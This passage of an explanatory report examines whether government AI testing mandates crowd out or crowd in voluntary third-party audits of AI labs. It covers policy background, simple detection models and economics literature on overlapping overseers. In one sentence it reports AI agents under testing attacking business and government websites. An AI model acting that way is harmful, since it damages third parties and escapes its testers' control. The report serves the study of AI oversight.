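# Government testing mandates and voluntary third-party audits of AI labs: how each affects the other

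## What government testing and private audits of AI labs are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI systems as general-purpose AI models, and the products that run on them, whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A small number of companies, called AI labs, develop these systems. Government bodies test the models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Private evaluators and auditors, some of them nonprofit research groups, also test models and sometimes check how the lab itself behaves. They mostly get access because the lab allows it. All of these are overseers, meaning outside bodies that examine a lab and can act on what they find. An insurer can also be an overseer.

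Several governments are considering whether to make testing of AI systems compulsory. A government testing mandate legally requires a lab to have its system tested by the state or by someone the state accepts. A voluntary third-party audit is an examination by an independent body that the lab agrees to without being legally required to. The effect of a mandate on voluntary audits isn't obvious.

A lab might already give an outside evaluator a few weeks with each new model before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would also require the lab to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, and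 possibly 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats. If Congress passed a law like this and left the evaluator's contract alone, would the evaluator do more, less or the same?

If the NSA tests a lab's models, an outside evaluator might do less testing. The lab has a limited number of engineers who can set up access and answer questions, and the NSA would take some of their time. The evaluator might also decide its own hacking tests aren't worth running if the NSA runs better ones. But the evaluator might instead do more, because a lab facing a government review has a reason to pay someone to find the problems first. Or its work might not change, because it and the NSA test for different things.

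People who work on the policy also disagree. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, worries more about labs that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, cites a commenter who saw few incentives for companies to hire outside auditors unless the law or their clients demand it. These are judgments about incentives by people with experience in the field, not measurements at AI labs.

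### Four arrangements

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "testing" for arrangements that differ in who does the work and who decides whether it happens, so it helps to name each one.

- State testing: government staff run the model themselves and judge the results. The NSA review in the Gottheimer bill is an example.
- Ordered self-testing: the law tells the lab to test its own system. Some of the commenters in the NTIA report preferred a version of this, compulsory internal impact assessments, to independent audits of high-risk systems.
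- Ordered audit: the law tells the lab to hire an independent auditor. Illinois will require annual compliance audits of this kind from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*, a survey of the new rules by a lawyer at the firm Baker McKenzie.
- Invited audit: the lab picks an outside body and lets it in under a contract. As Brundage and colleagues describe current practice, the public rarely sees the terms, and the lab can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes.

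Audits that a government orders and audits that a lab invites are the easiest to confuse, because the same firm could do both, with the same staff and paid by the same lab. The difference is that a lab can end an audit it invited. California has taken a step toward regulating auditors. A 2026 law sets standards for independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that a government licenses or designates, and a separate law creates a registry of evaluators.

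Much government testing in the United States was still formally voluntary in early December 2026, although it sounds compulsory. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the order bars reading that section as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA has a key role in the program, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part, DiMolfetta (2026)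 reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily count the government's tests.

The bills that would change this had not become law. Tam, writing in late November, reported the same of federal proposals for independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations. The House had referred Gottheimer's bill to committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), dated December 1, cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and that her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

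"Voluntary" here means that the law doesn't require labs to take part, though they may still feel considerable pressure to do so. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the June order leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, a leading lab, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Because of this, labs may not see a request for access as entirely optional.

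The government now applies the same pressure to private audits. In September 2026 a group of AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. On December 3 officials met six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), and the White House said afterwards that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Three federal agencies also recommended independent external auditors in the incident practices they published on October 16, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. No federal statute requires the audits under the accord, so they are legally invited, but politically they fall between invited and ordered. Anyone studying how a mandate affects voluntary auditing has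 to decide how to classify them.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what the system can do. For example, an evaluator might give the model a computer network with a known flaw and record whether it breaks in. A company audit checks whether the lab does what it says. If a lab has promised that only a few employees can copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), an auditor can read the access logs and interview staff. Either check can easily miss a problem that the other would find. A model might fail every hacking task while the logs show that hundreds of people can copy its weights, or a lab with excellent security might be about to release a dangerous model.

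Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions that come from examining one component and treating it as the whole. Their central example for AI is that a model used only inside the lab can still do harm, a risk that tests of released products would miss. They also want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction, which is a wider range of risks than government testers usually cover. Some of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators that would probably get more work if auditing spread, which is a reason to read its recommendations with some care, though the paper also describes evaluators' current practice unfavorably.

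The main bodies divide roughly along this line.

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), tests models for the federal government under agreements that it makes with developers.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's testing body.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
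- METR is a nonprofit evaluator best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research is an evaluator that specializes in deceptive behavior by models.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards and policy for audits, and led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

CAISI's page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new official name is in line with a September order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which TechRadar describes in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The agreements on the page are still voluntary. The page describes fairly narrow model testing, with national-security evaluations limited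 to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examine which parts of AI audits public bodies should do and which private bodies should do. They distinguish audits of governance, security and the model itself, and divide each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. They studied how nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly American, share out these steps. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. Across the nine cases, the state did more where the information was sensitive, the checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and third parties could suffer serious harm.

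Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that only need the model's outputs. The study looked at who audits in each industry but did not measure whether the audits worked, so it shows that a division of labor is common but not whether it is good.

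Still, the division matters for the lab in the opening example. If its outside evaluator runs hacking tests, the NSA review duplicates much of that work. If the evaluator instead audits how the lab protects its weights and makes safety decisions, a federal test of cyber capabilities duplicates almost none of it. A mandate could still hurt that audit in other ways, for instance by leaving the lab with less patience for outside audits. In the other direction, Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

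### Crowding out and crowding in

Crowding out means that one overseer does less because another does more, and crowding in means that it does more because the other does more. Crowding out might happen because the two overseers' efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that more effort by one lowers the return on the other's. Crowding in might happen because their efforts are strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one raises that return.

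Suppose two friends agree to read your job application. If both look for spelling mistakes, each mistake the first friend catches leaves one fewer for the second to find. An hour of the second friend's time now achieves less, so she will probably skim. Their efforts are strategic substitutes, and her skimming is called crowding out. Suppose instead that the first friend clarifies your most confusing sentences. The second friend can now follow the argument and notice where it fails, so an hour of her time achieves more. Their efforts are then strategic complements, and if she reads more closely as a result, that is called crowding in.

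The return on effort doesn't settle the matter, though. You could thank the first friend and never send the letter to the second, however useful her reading would have been. A lab has exactly this power over an auditor that it has invited, and it lacks the power over an agency with a mandate. So a mandate could crowd out voluntary audits even where the two kinds of work are complements, if labs decide that one examination is enough. (Economists have built formal models of these effects, some about how hard each overseer searches and others about the type of pressure it applies.)

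Crowding is also hard to identify in practice because the definitions require a causal link. In 2026 federal testing grew, and the heads of leading labs committed to outside evaluations of their models. Government testing could have prompted those commitments, which would be crowding in. But Jefferson Public Radio reports that they came after AI agents undergoing tests carried out a series of attacks on business and government websites, and the attacks alone could have prompted them. Showing crowding in would require some idea of what the labs would have done after the same attacks without government testing.

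### Number, depth and safety

Even where the cause is clear, "more auditing" can mean different things. The simplest measure is the number of audits. That number goes up if all six companies at the December meeting hire an auditor on time, and anyone can check it.

The depth of an audit is harder to check. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs, and consider the top two not yet feasible. A hired auditor could therefore do anything from reading the lab's own documents to spending months with its training records and staff, and the announcement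 of the contract would look the same.

If O'Shaughnessy is right, a legal requirement produces more audits but shallower ones. Invited audits can also be shallow, because the auditor wants to be invited back. Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan that this makes them cautious, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and she wonders what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when ratings were plentiful but sellers could in effect shop for the ones they wanted.

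Audits are a means to safer conduct by labs, such as fixing a weak safeguard, delaying a risky release or securing model weights. That conduct can improve even while auditing declines. Under the Gottheimer bill, a lab could generally deploy a model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA found a serious flaw and the lab had to repair it, the lab would be safer even if its outside evaluator had cut its own testing in half. But the bill would also let a lab deploy if the government missed its deadline, so if the agency were understaffed, the law could leave the evaluator doing less testing and the lab no safer.

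## How one overseer's search effort changes another's

Suppose the NSA and an outside auditor both test a new model that has one serious flaw, such as a safeguard that a simple trick can disable. The NSA finds the flaw with probability g and the auditor with probability a. Each decides how hard to search before learning what the other found, and if one misses the flaw, the other is no more likely to miss it. A higher g can make the auditor's work more or less useful, depending on who has to find the flaw for the lab to fix it.

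### Two rules for acting on a finding

Under an either-suffices rule, the lab fixes the flaw if at least one overseer finds it. The flaw survives only if both miss it, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − g). Total detection, D, is therefore

D = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − g) = a + g − ag.

The derivative of D with respect to a is 1 − g, which is the value of a little more effort by the auditor. An extra percentage point of a adds a full point to total detection when the government doesn't test at all, but only half a point when it finds half of all flaws, because the government would have found half of the auditor's new catches anyway. The cross-derivative with respect to a and g is −1, so more effort by either overseer reduces the return on the other's, which makes their efforts strategic substitutes.

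Under a both-must-agree rule, the lab fixes the flaw only if both overseers find it, so total detection is D = ag. The derivative with respect to a is g, and the cross-derivative is +1, so the efforts are strategic complements. The auditor's finding is worthless if the government never finds anything, and it becomes more useful as the government gets better at confirming it.

Delaying a model only when both overseers condemn it misses more flaws than delaying it when either does, but it also produces fewer false alarms. If each overseer independently condemns 10% of harmless models, requiring both to agree would delay 1% of them, while letting either one decide would delay 19%. A government worried about delaying harmless products might accept the missed flaws.

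### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the rules work. Detecting the flaw is worth V to the auditor, no matter who finds it. Searching well enough to find it with probability a costs the auditor c·a²/2, so each extra percentage point costs more than the one before. The auditor chooses a to maximize V·D − c·a²/2, where D is the probability that anyone finds the flaw.

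Under the either-suffices rule, the best choice of a satisfies V(1 − g) = c·a, so a = 0.6(1 − g) when V/c = 0.6. Under the both-must-agree rule, the same steps give a = 0.6g.

| Government's chance (g) | Auditor's chance, either suffices | Total detection | Total if the auditor had stayed at 60% | Auditor's chance, both must agree | Total detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
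| 20% | 48% | 58.4% | 68% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 65% | 80% | 30% | 15% |

Under the either-suffices rule, a weak government test slightly lowers total detection. When g rises from zero by one point, the government catches 0.4 points of flaws that the auditor was missing, but the auditor cuts its own chance of detection by 0.6 points, for a net loss of 0.2. Total detection keeps falling until g reaches about 17%, and returns to 60% only when g reaches 33%. The fall never exceeds two points, and it happens only if the auditor was searching hard to begin with. If V/c were below 0.5, government testing would raise total detection from the start.

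The bigger effect is on how much a good government test raises detection. With g at 50%, detection rises by only 5 points, compared with the 20 it would have risen if the auditor had not changed its search effort.

The analysis so far treats the government's effort as fixed, which suits a mandate because a statute can require an agency to test regardless of what the auditor does. If the government instead chooses its effort in the same way as the auditor, with the same values and costs, each settles at 37.5% and total detection is 60.9%, barely better than the auditor alone. The main gain is lower cost, since the two together spend about 22% less than the lone auditor did.

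When both overseers must agree, government testing leads the auditor to search harder, but total detection can still be low. If g is 50%, the auditor's chance of detection is 30% under either rule. That is up from zero without government testing when both must agree, and down from 60% when one overseer's finding is enough. Total detection is 15% under the first rule and 65% under the second. If both overseers choose their effort under the both-must-agree rule, each puts in only 60% of what the other does, so the only equilibrium is no effort by either. A mandate that fixes g at a positive level would at least prevent this.

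### Which rule a lab faces

Lawyers have different names for this distinction. In *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, Parisi, Schulz and Klick call competence "alternative" when one body's action is enough to have legal effect, and "concurrent" when several bodies must all act. In their example, two offices control who may work as a barber, and under concurrent competence a barber needs a license from both.

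The either-suffices rule applies to detecting flaws even when a release needs both overseers' approval, so it's easy to apply the rule to AI labs the wrong way round. If a barber needs both licenses, either office can keep him out of work by refusing. Likewise, if a law let a lab release a model only when the NSA and an auditor both approved, either could stop the release with its own finding.

Most real arrangements probably fall between the two rules, and a small extension of the model covers them. Let the lab always fix a flaw that both overseers find. If only the government finds it, the lab fixes it with probability t, and if only the auditor finds it, with probability s. Then

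D = ag + s·a(1 − g) + t·g(1 − a),

and the cross-derivative is 1 − s − t. The efforts are substitutes if s + t is more than 1 and complements if it is less. A lab that ignores most lone warnings, with s and t both at 0.3, makes its overseers complements, because each needs the other in order to be heard. Under the Gottheimer bill a lab could generally deploy only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, so t would be close to 1. The efforts would then be substitutes unless the lab almost never listened to its auditor.

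The auditor might still do more after such a law. With t at 1, the return on its effort is s(1 − g), and a lab that expects the NSA to find a flaw and force a repair may take an earlier warning from its auditor more seriously. If s rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while g rose from zero to 0.3, the auditor's return would rise from 0.5 to 0.63. (Penalties and minimum standards can change s and t as well.)

### Regulators whose jobs overlap

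Economists have used these two rules to study antitrust enforcement. In many countries a competition authority polices the whole economy while a separate regulator watches one industry, such as telecommunications or energy. *Keeping Both Eyes Wide Open* (Barros, Hoernig and Nilssen, 2008) models one competition authority and two industry regulators, all looking for violations. It calls the either-suffices rule "competition" and the both-must-agree rule "collaboration". When the authority searches more, an industry regulator searches less under competition and more under collaboration, which matches the sign of the cross-derivative in each case.

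The proof assumes that spending more always raises an agency's chance of finding a violation, but that each extra euro raises it by less. It also assumes that the agencies choose their effort at the same time. How often firms break the rules is assumed not to depend on how hard anyone searches, although Barros and colleagues report that their main results hold if firms choose whether to break the rules or try to hide the evidence. Finally, the proof assumes that agencies never accuse an innocent firm, because courts and appeals reject false accusations. This is harder to defend for AI labs, where an evaluator's warning could delay a release without any court reviewing it.

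They also find that collaboration always has an equilibrium in which nobody searches, as in the worked example, but they assume that another exists with positive effort. The worked example has no equilibrium with positive effort because V/c is below 1, so its complete collapse of effort is an extreme case.

They add a budget to the simple model. The competition authority has a fixed amount to divide between the two industries, which links regulators who never deal with each other. If the telecommunications regulator searches harder under the either-suffices rule, the authority moves staff from telecommunications to energy. The energy regulator then does less because its own work has become less useful. The main result of a later version, Barros, Hoernig and Nilssen's *Transversal Agency and Crowding Out*, is that more monitoring by one industry regulator causes others to do less. The 2008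 paper adds an exception. If the authority works under a different rule in each industry, more effort by one industry regulator raises the other's.

An AI evaluator with a fixed staff and several client labs is in much the same position as the competition authority. Suppose it has the same kind of costs as before, tests two labs, and would find 60% of the flaws at each. If the government starts finding half the flaws at one lab, the evaluator's best use of an unchanged budget is to cut the share it finds there to 38% and raise the share it finds at the other lab to 76%. Someone who looked only at the first lab would see crowding out, although the evaluator's total effort hasn't changed. The total share of flaws found rises at both labs, to 69% at the first and 76% at the second. The damage from crowding out therefore depends a lot on whether the auditor can use the time elsewhere.

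The rule in force also determines whether the authority makes up for a lenient regulator. Barros and colleagues find that under the either-suffices rule, the authority puts more effort into the industry whose regulator cares less about consumers, because less searching happens there. Under the both-must-agree rule, it puts more effort into the industry whose regulator cares more, which widens the gap between industries.

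All of this is theory about antitrust. Financial auditing is a closer comparison, since some countries require joint audits, in which two firms audit a company separately and sign one report. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) models joint audits in which each firm can save money by relying on the other's work. In the model, two big firms together produce evidence as precise as one big firm alone, for lower fees. This resembles the worked example, where a second overseer mostly saved money. A big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence than the big firm alone, because the small firm pays more for the same precision and loses less if the accounts turn out to be wrong. A well-funded agency and a small nonprofit evaluator might be a similarly unequal pair, though neither is liable for a lab's flaws the way auditors are for a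 company's accounts.

The evidence from actual joint audits is less discouraging. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) compares French companies, which must have joint audits, with companies elsewhere in Europe. The French companies paid higher fees and had lower audit risk, and Biswas and colleagues read the higher fees as a sign of extra effort. Fees are an imperfect measure of effort because coordinating two firms also costs money, which *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* leaves out of its main analysis. But coordination costs wouldn't explain the lower risk. The comparison isn't decisive, since France may differ from its neighbors in other ways that matter, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a second examiner always makes the first one work less hard.

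Most companies don't seem to want a second auditor unless the law requires one. Denmark ended its joint audit mandate in 2005, after 75 years, and by 2009 only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one auditor.

Those being overseen can also take advantage of overseers who rely on each other. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action*, studied dozens of US agencies over 24 years and found that they make policy jointly when this helps them exploit free-riding among the congressional committees meant to oversee them. By analogy, a lab could invite several evaluators to examine the same thing, hoping that each assumes the others have been thorough. This is a guess, but it's a reason to be careful with models that treat the lab's behavior as fixed.

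### Shared blind spots

Some flaws are harder to find than others. If the NSA misses a flaw, that is some evidence that the flaw is hard to find, so the auditor is more likely to miss it too, even if the two overseers never speak to each other. The basic model leaves out this effect because it treats the two searches as independent.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) modelled this for software testing in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. For each fault, a method has some probability of missing it. The chance that two methods both miss a randomly chosen fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss probabilities across faults. If you use the same method twice, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so repeating a method never does better than independence predicts, and it does worse whenever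 some faults are harder for that method to find than others. Two different methods can do better than independence predicts if each tends to catch the faults the other tends to miss.

Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea on data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program had eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed, while 81% of the readers missed another that 28% of the testers missed. From these rates, they calculated that two readers would leave 25.3% of the faults in that program and two testers 32.9%. One of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In the first program, the two methods had a slight tendency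 to miss the same faults, so one of each would leave 19.9% rather than the expected 19.4%, but this was still less than two readers or two testers would leave. Sixteen faults and a group of students are too small a sample for precise figures, but mixing methods helped in both programs.

Overseers of AI labs could also share blind spots if they use language models to write tests or grade results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using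 a different measure of similarity. An agency and an auditor that each used the best available model might therefore miss many of the same problems.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the loss in language models that judge other models' answers. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which means the ten carry only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The researchers recommend checking judges on a small set of cases with known answers to find the mistakes they share. Overseers could do the same by planting flaws in a test model, much as in the railway experiment.

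None of these studies looked at how hard people search, so working out what they imply for crowding out takes another calculation. Suppose flaws come in two equally common kinds, hacking flaws and others, and the auditor is three times as good at finding hacking flaws. If it finds 60% of all flaws, it finds 90% of the hacking flaws and 30% of the rest. Total detection under the either-suffices rule becomes D = a + g − m·a·g, where m measures how much the overseers' strengths overlap. The auditor's best choice is then a = 0.6(1 − m·g). In each row below, the government finds 20% of all flaws, and total detection without the government would be 60%.

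| What the government is good at | Overlap (m) | Auditor's chance | Total detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking flaws, like the auditor | 1.25 | 45% | 53.8% |
| Both kinds equally | 1 | 48% | 58.4% |
| The other kind | 0.75 | 51% | 63.4% |
| Only flaws that the auditor can't find | 0 | 60% | 80% |

Shared blind spots make crowding out worse. The auditor cuts back further because the government catches more of what the auditor would have caught, and both remain weak on everything else. If the auditor doesn't know about the overlap, its detection rate stays at 48% and total detection is 56%, but everyone involved believes it is 58.4%.

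### Dividing up the risks

In the last row of the table, the government and the auditor divide the work cleanly, and this is the only case in which the auditor doesn't cut back at all. CAISI's national-security tests and an audit of whether a lab keeps its own promises come fairly close to this, so the cross-derivative is near zero and a mandate gives the auditor little reason to do less.

An auditor can also create this division itself. One that used to run hacking tests could respond to an NSA mandate by reassigning its staff to review access logs and internal safety decisions. There would be fewer outside hacking tests, but the lab would face a broader examination.

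Dividing the search between overseers can leave some risks undetected, though. If only the NSA looks for biological risks, nobody else is looking for the ones it misses. Two overseers may also each assume that a flaw is the other's responsibility, so neither looks for it. Some overlap is a useful backup if the overseers use different methods.

The boundary between the two overseers' work may also move. Li (2019) argues that models of competition between regulatory agencies with overlapping jurisdictions should allow for agencies' tendency to expand. An agency with a mandate to test for cyber threats could start examining the lab's security practices, and an auditor that had specialized in those practices to avoid overlap would then face it anyway. Li advises whoever is in charge of the agencies to police and coordinate the competition between them, which suggests that a mandate should state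 its limits.

Overseers can also differ in their aims. In *Policymaking with Multiple Agencies*, two agencies gather information and can share it. If their aims are similar, they free-ride on each other, and Congress may do better to merge them. If they disagree strongly, Congress gets better policy by keeping both, since disagreement may lead them to gather more information, although it also distorts what they share. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), a politician chooses how many agencies to give the same job. Extra agencies help when their aims differ from the politician's, but they help less if even one agency's aims are already close to the politician's.

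Private audits of AI labs are therefore most worth protecting where they cover risks that the government doesn't prioritize. An agency that cares mainly about national security, for example, has little reason to check whether a product encourages addiction. Losing an auditor that repeats the agency's work with the same goals would matter least.

### Wanting to find the flaw first

The worked example assumes that the auditor cares only whether somebody finds the flaw. Real evaluators presumably also want credit, because a striking discovery brings clients and attention. If the auditor instead values only being first, and each overseer is first half the time when both find the flaw, the auditor's chance of being first is a(1 − g) + ag/2, or a(1 − g/2). Its best choice then becomes a = 0.6(1 − g/2).

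With g at 50%, the auditor now searches well enough to find 45% of flaws instead of 30%, and total detection is 72.5% instead of 65%. At g = 20%, total detection rises to 63.2%, so a weak government test no longer lowers it. Rivalry halves the cutback, but the auditor still does less than it would alone. If the NSA always finishes first, however, the auditor gets credit only for what the NSA missed, and its effort falls as far as in the original example.

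Fear of embarrassment does more than hope of credit to keep an auditor searching. If the earlier auditor, which values detection whoever achieves it, also suffers a loss L whenever the government finds a flaw it missed, the return on its effort becomes V(1 − g) + L·g. As g rises, the first term falls and the second rises. If L equals V, these changes cancel out and the auditor searches as hard as it did alone. If L is larger than V, government testing crowds the auditor in, even though a finding by either one is enough. With L/c at 0.9 and g at 50%, the auditor raises its chance of finding the flaw from 60% to 75%, and total detection reaches 87.5%.

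This works only if the auditor's clients learn what the auditor missed, which is far from certain when the NSA won't say which companies take part in its tests. But sharing everything could backfire. In Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, overseers search too little when whatever one of them learns reaches all the others.

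## What happens when overseers share or withhold findings

Economists call it common agency when one person or organization, the agent, answers to several others, the principals. A bank with two regulators is in this position, and so is an AI lab if a federal agency, an auditor and an insurer can each reward or punish it. In models of common agency, each principal tries to influence the agent separately, and the principals may learn from each other's findings.

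### Waiting for someone else to pay

Gailmard modelled two legislative committees that oversee one government agency. The agency carries out a project that both committees want. Only the agency knows how much the project has to cost, so it can blame waste on bad luck. Either committee can pay C for an audit, which reveals the truth with probability π, and both committees then learn the result.

Suppose that knowing the truth is worth G to each committee. The first audit finds it with probability π, so that audit is worth πG to each. A second audit helps only if the first one failed, so it is worth π(1 − π)G to each. Each committee compares the cost of an audit, C, with its own benefit and ignores the other's equal benefit. If C is between πG and 2πG, neither will pay for the first audit, although their combined benefit exceeds its cost. The same is true of the second audit if C is between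 π(1 − π)G and 2π(1 − π)G.

This table uses made-up values of G = 100 and π = 80%.

| Cost of an audit | Audits the committees carry out | Audits that would be best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 to 32 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 to 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 to 160 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 160 | 0 | 0 |

The committees want the same things from the agency, so there are too few audits only because they decide separately. Gailmard also assumes that they reach the best equilibrium, as in the third row, where one committee audits and the other doesn't. Real committees might each hold out, hoping the other will audit.

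When audits are more reliable, too few happen over a wider range of costs, and the committees can end up worse off. Suppose an audit costs 20 and works 70% of the time. A second audit is then worth 21 to each committee, so both carry one out, and the chance that they learn the truth is 91%. If audits improve to 75%, a second one is worth only 18.75, so only one committee carries one out. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75%, and the committees' combined gain after costs falls from 142 to 130.

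A committee that audits may also gain a benefit it doesn't have to share, such as news coverage for exposing waste. If that benefit were large enough, both committees would audit.

Secrecy would also make the committees audit more, but it would reduce their combined gain. Suppose an audit costs 50, works 80% of the time and helps only the committee that pays for it. Both would then audit, and the chance that at least one learns the truth would be 96%, compared with 80% when they share. But their combined gain would be 60 instead of 110, because they would pay for two audits and each would know only its own result. Sharing also helps in Gailmard's model because two committees that don't know the truth coordinate their rewards to the agency badly and get less effort from it than a single committee would. This problem disappears once both know the truth.

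Gailmard suggests that the model could, with some changes, describe several regulators overseeing a firm. For AI labs, it probably understates the shortage of audits, because an auditor's discovery that an AI system's safeguards don't work benefits the public as well as the other overseers. The auditor has no more reason to consider the public's benefit than theirs.

### Too little monitoring, or too much

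In other models of common agency, overseers can monitor too much. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) studies two financiers who fund an entrepreneur. Only the entrepreneur knows the profit. Each financier can demand a payment and spend money on monitoring, which recovers part of the profit for both. Their monitoring efforts combine as they do under the either-suffices rule. The paper compares what the financiers do separately with what they would do if they merged.

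If the financiers share one monitor and split its cost, but negotiate their payments separately, they monitor too much. They keep going until the marginal cost is twice what a merged financier would accept, because each pays only half of it. Two other effects cancel out in the model. Each financier has to give half of whatever monitoring recovers to the other, which discourages monitoring. But an entrepreneur who accepts more monitoring also pays the other financier less, which makes it cheaper for each financier to get more monitoring accepted.

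When two financiers monitor separately and can't see each other's effort, they free-ride. They monitor less than they would with a shared monitor, except at the highest profit, where neither arrangement involves monitoring. In some equilibria they also monitor less than a merged financier would. Several equilibria are possible because each financier's effort depends on how much it expects the other to monitor.

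Regulators who work separately can monitor too much. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators overseeing a firm that can work to cut its costs or divert money to itself. The regulators can monitor the firm for diverted money and set a target for its costs. Monitoring by one makes monitoring by the other more productive. Regulators who don't coordinate monitor more than those who coordinate fully, but they set easier cost targets, and the firm works less at cutting costs.

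In one worked example, the firm diverts less money under two uncoordinated regulators than under one. But monitoring in that example requires both regulators, so a lone regulator can't monitor at all and the setup favors having two. The order in which regulators act also matters. Caro Burnett and Carrasco point to a 1985 model by Baron in which the regulators act in turn, and one can free-ride on what the other has already learned.

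Too little monitoring seems the more likely problem for AI labs. The results that show too much monitoring depend on overseers who bargain with the agent over payments and can commit in advance to how much they will monitor. An insurer could do something like this by offering a lower premium to a lab that accepts inspections, but a government tester has no payment to bargain over. The financiers' model also treats profit as fixed, so monitoring only moves money from one person to another. Testing that finds a dangerous flaw prevents harm, so a level of effort that would be wasteful for financiers might be worthwhile for overseers of AI.

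### Choosing not to know

An overseer may also choose to learn less than it could. *Information Acquisition and Crowding Out in Regulatory Hierarchies* (Bentz) models a monopoly regulated by both a state and a federal agency. Neither agency knows the company's costs at first, and the federal agency relies at least partly on what the state agency finds out. If the two agencies have different aims, the state agency has a reason to learn less, because good information would help the federal agency overrule it.

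For example, a state regulator might want to cut the company's prices slightly, while the federal agency would cut them a lot if it knew that costs were low. The state regulator might then settle for a rough estimate of the costs. This leniency would make the regulator look captured by the company, even though it was only protecting its own policy. Bentz finds that decisions can be worse than with a single regulator.

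Bentz's model is about public regulators, so we can only infer whether an AI auditor would behave the same way. Suppose an auditor gains V from finding a flaw, because the lab will fix it. With probability r, the finding also leads the government to block the release, and the auditor loses K. This loss might be a contract, or it might reflect the auditor's view that a block is an overreaction. If searching reduces the auditor's payoff by c·a²/2, as in the previous section, the auditor does best by choosing a chance of finding the flaw of a = (V − rK)/c, or zero if that is negative.

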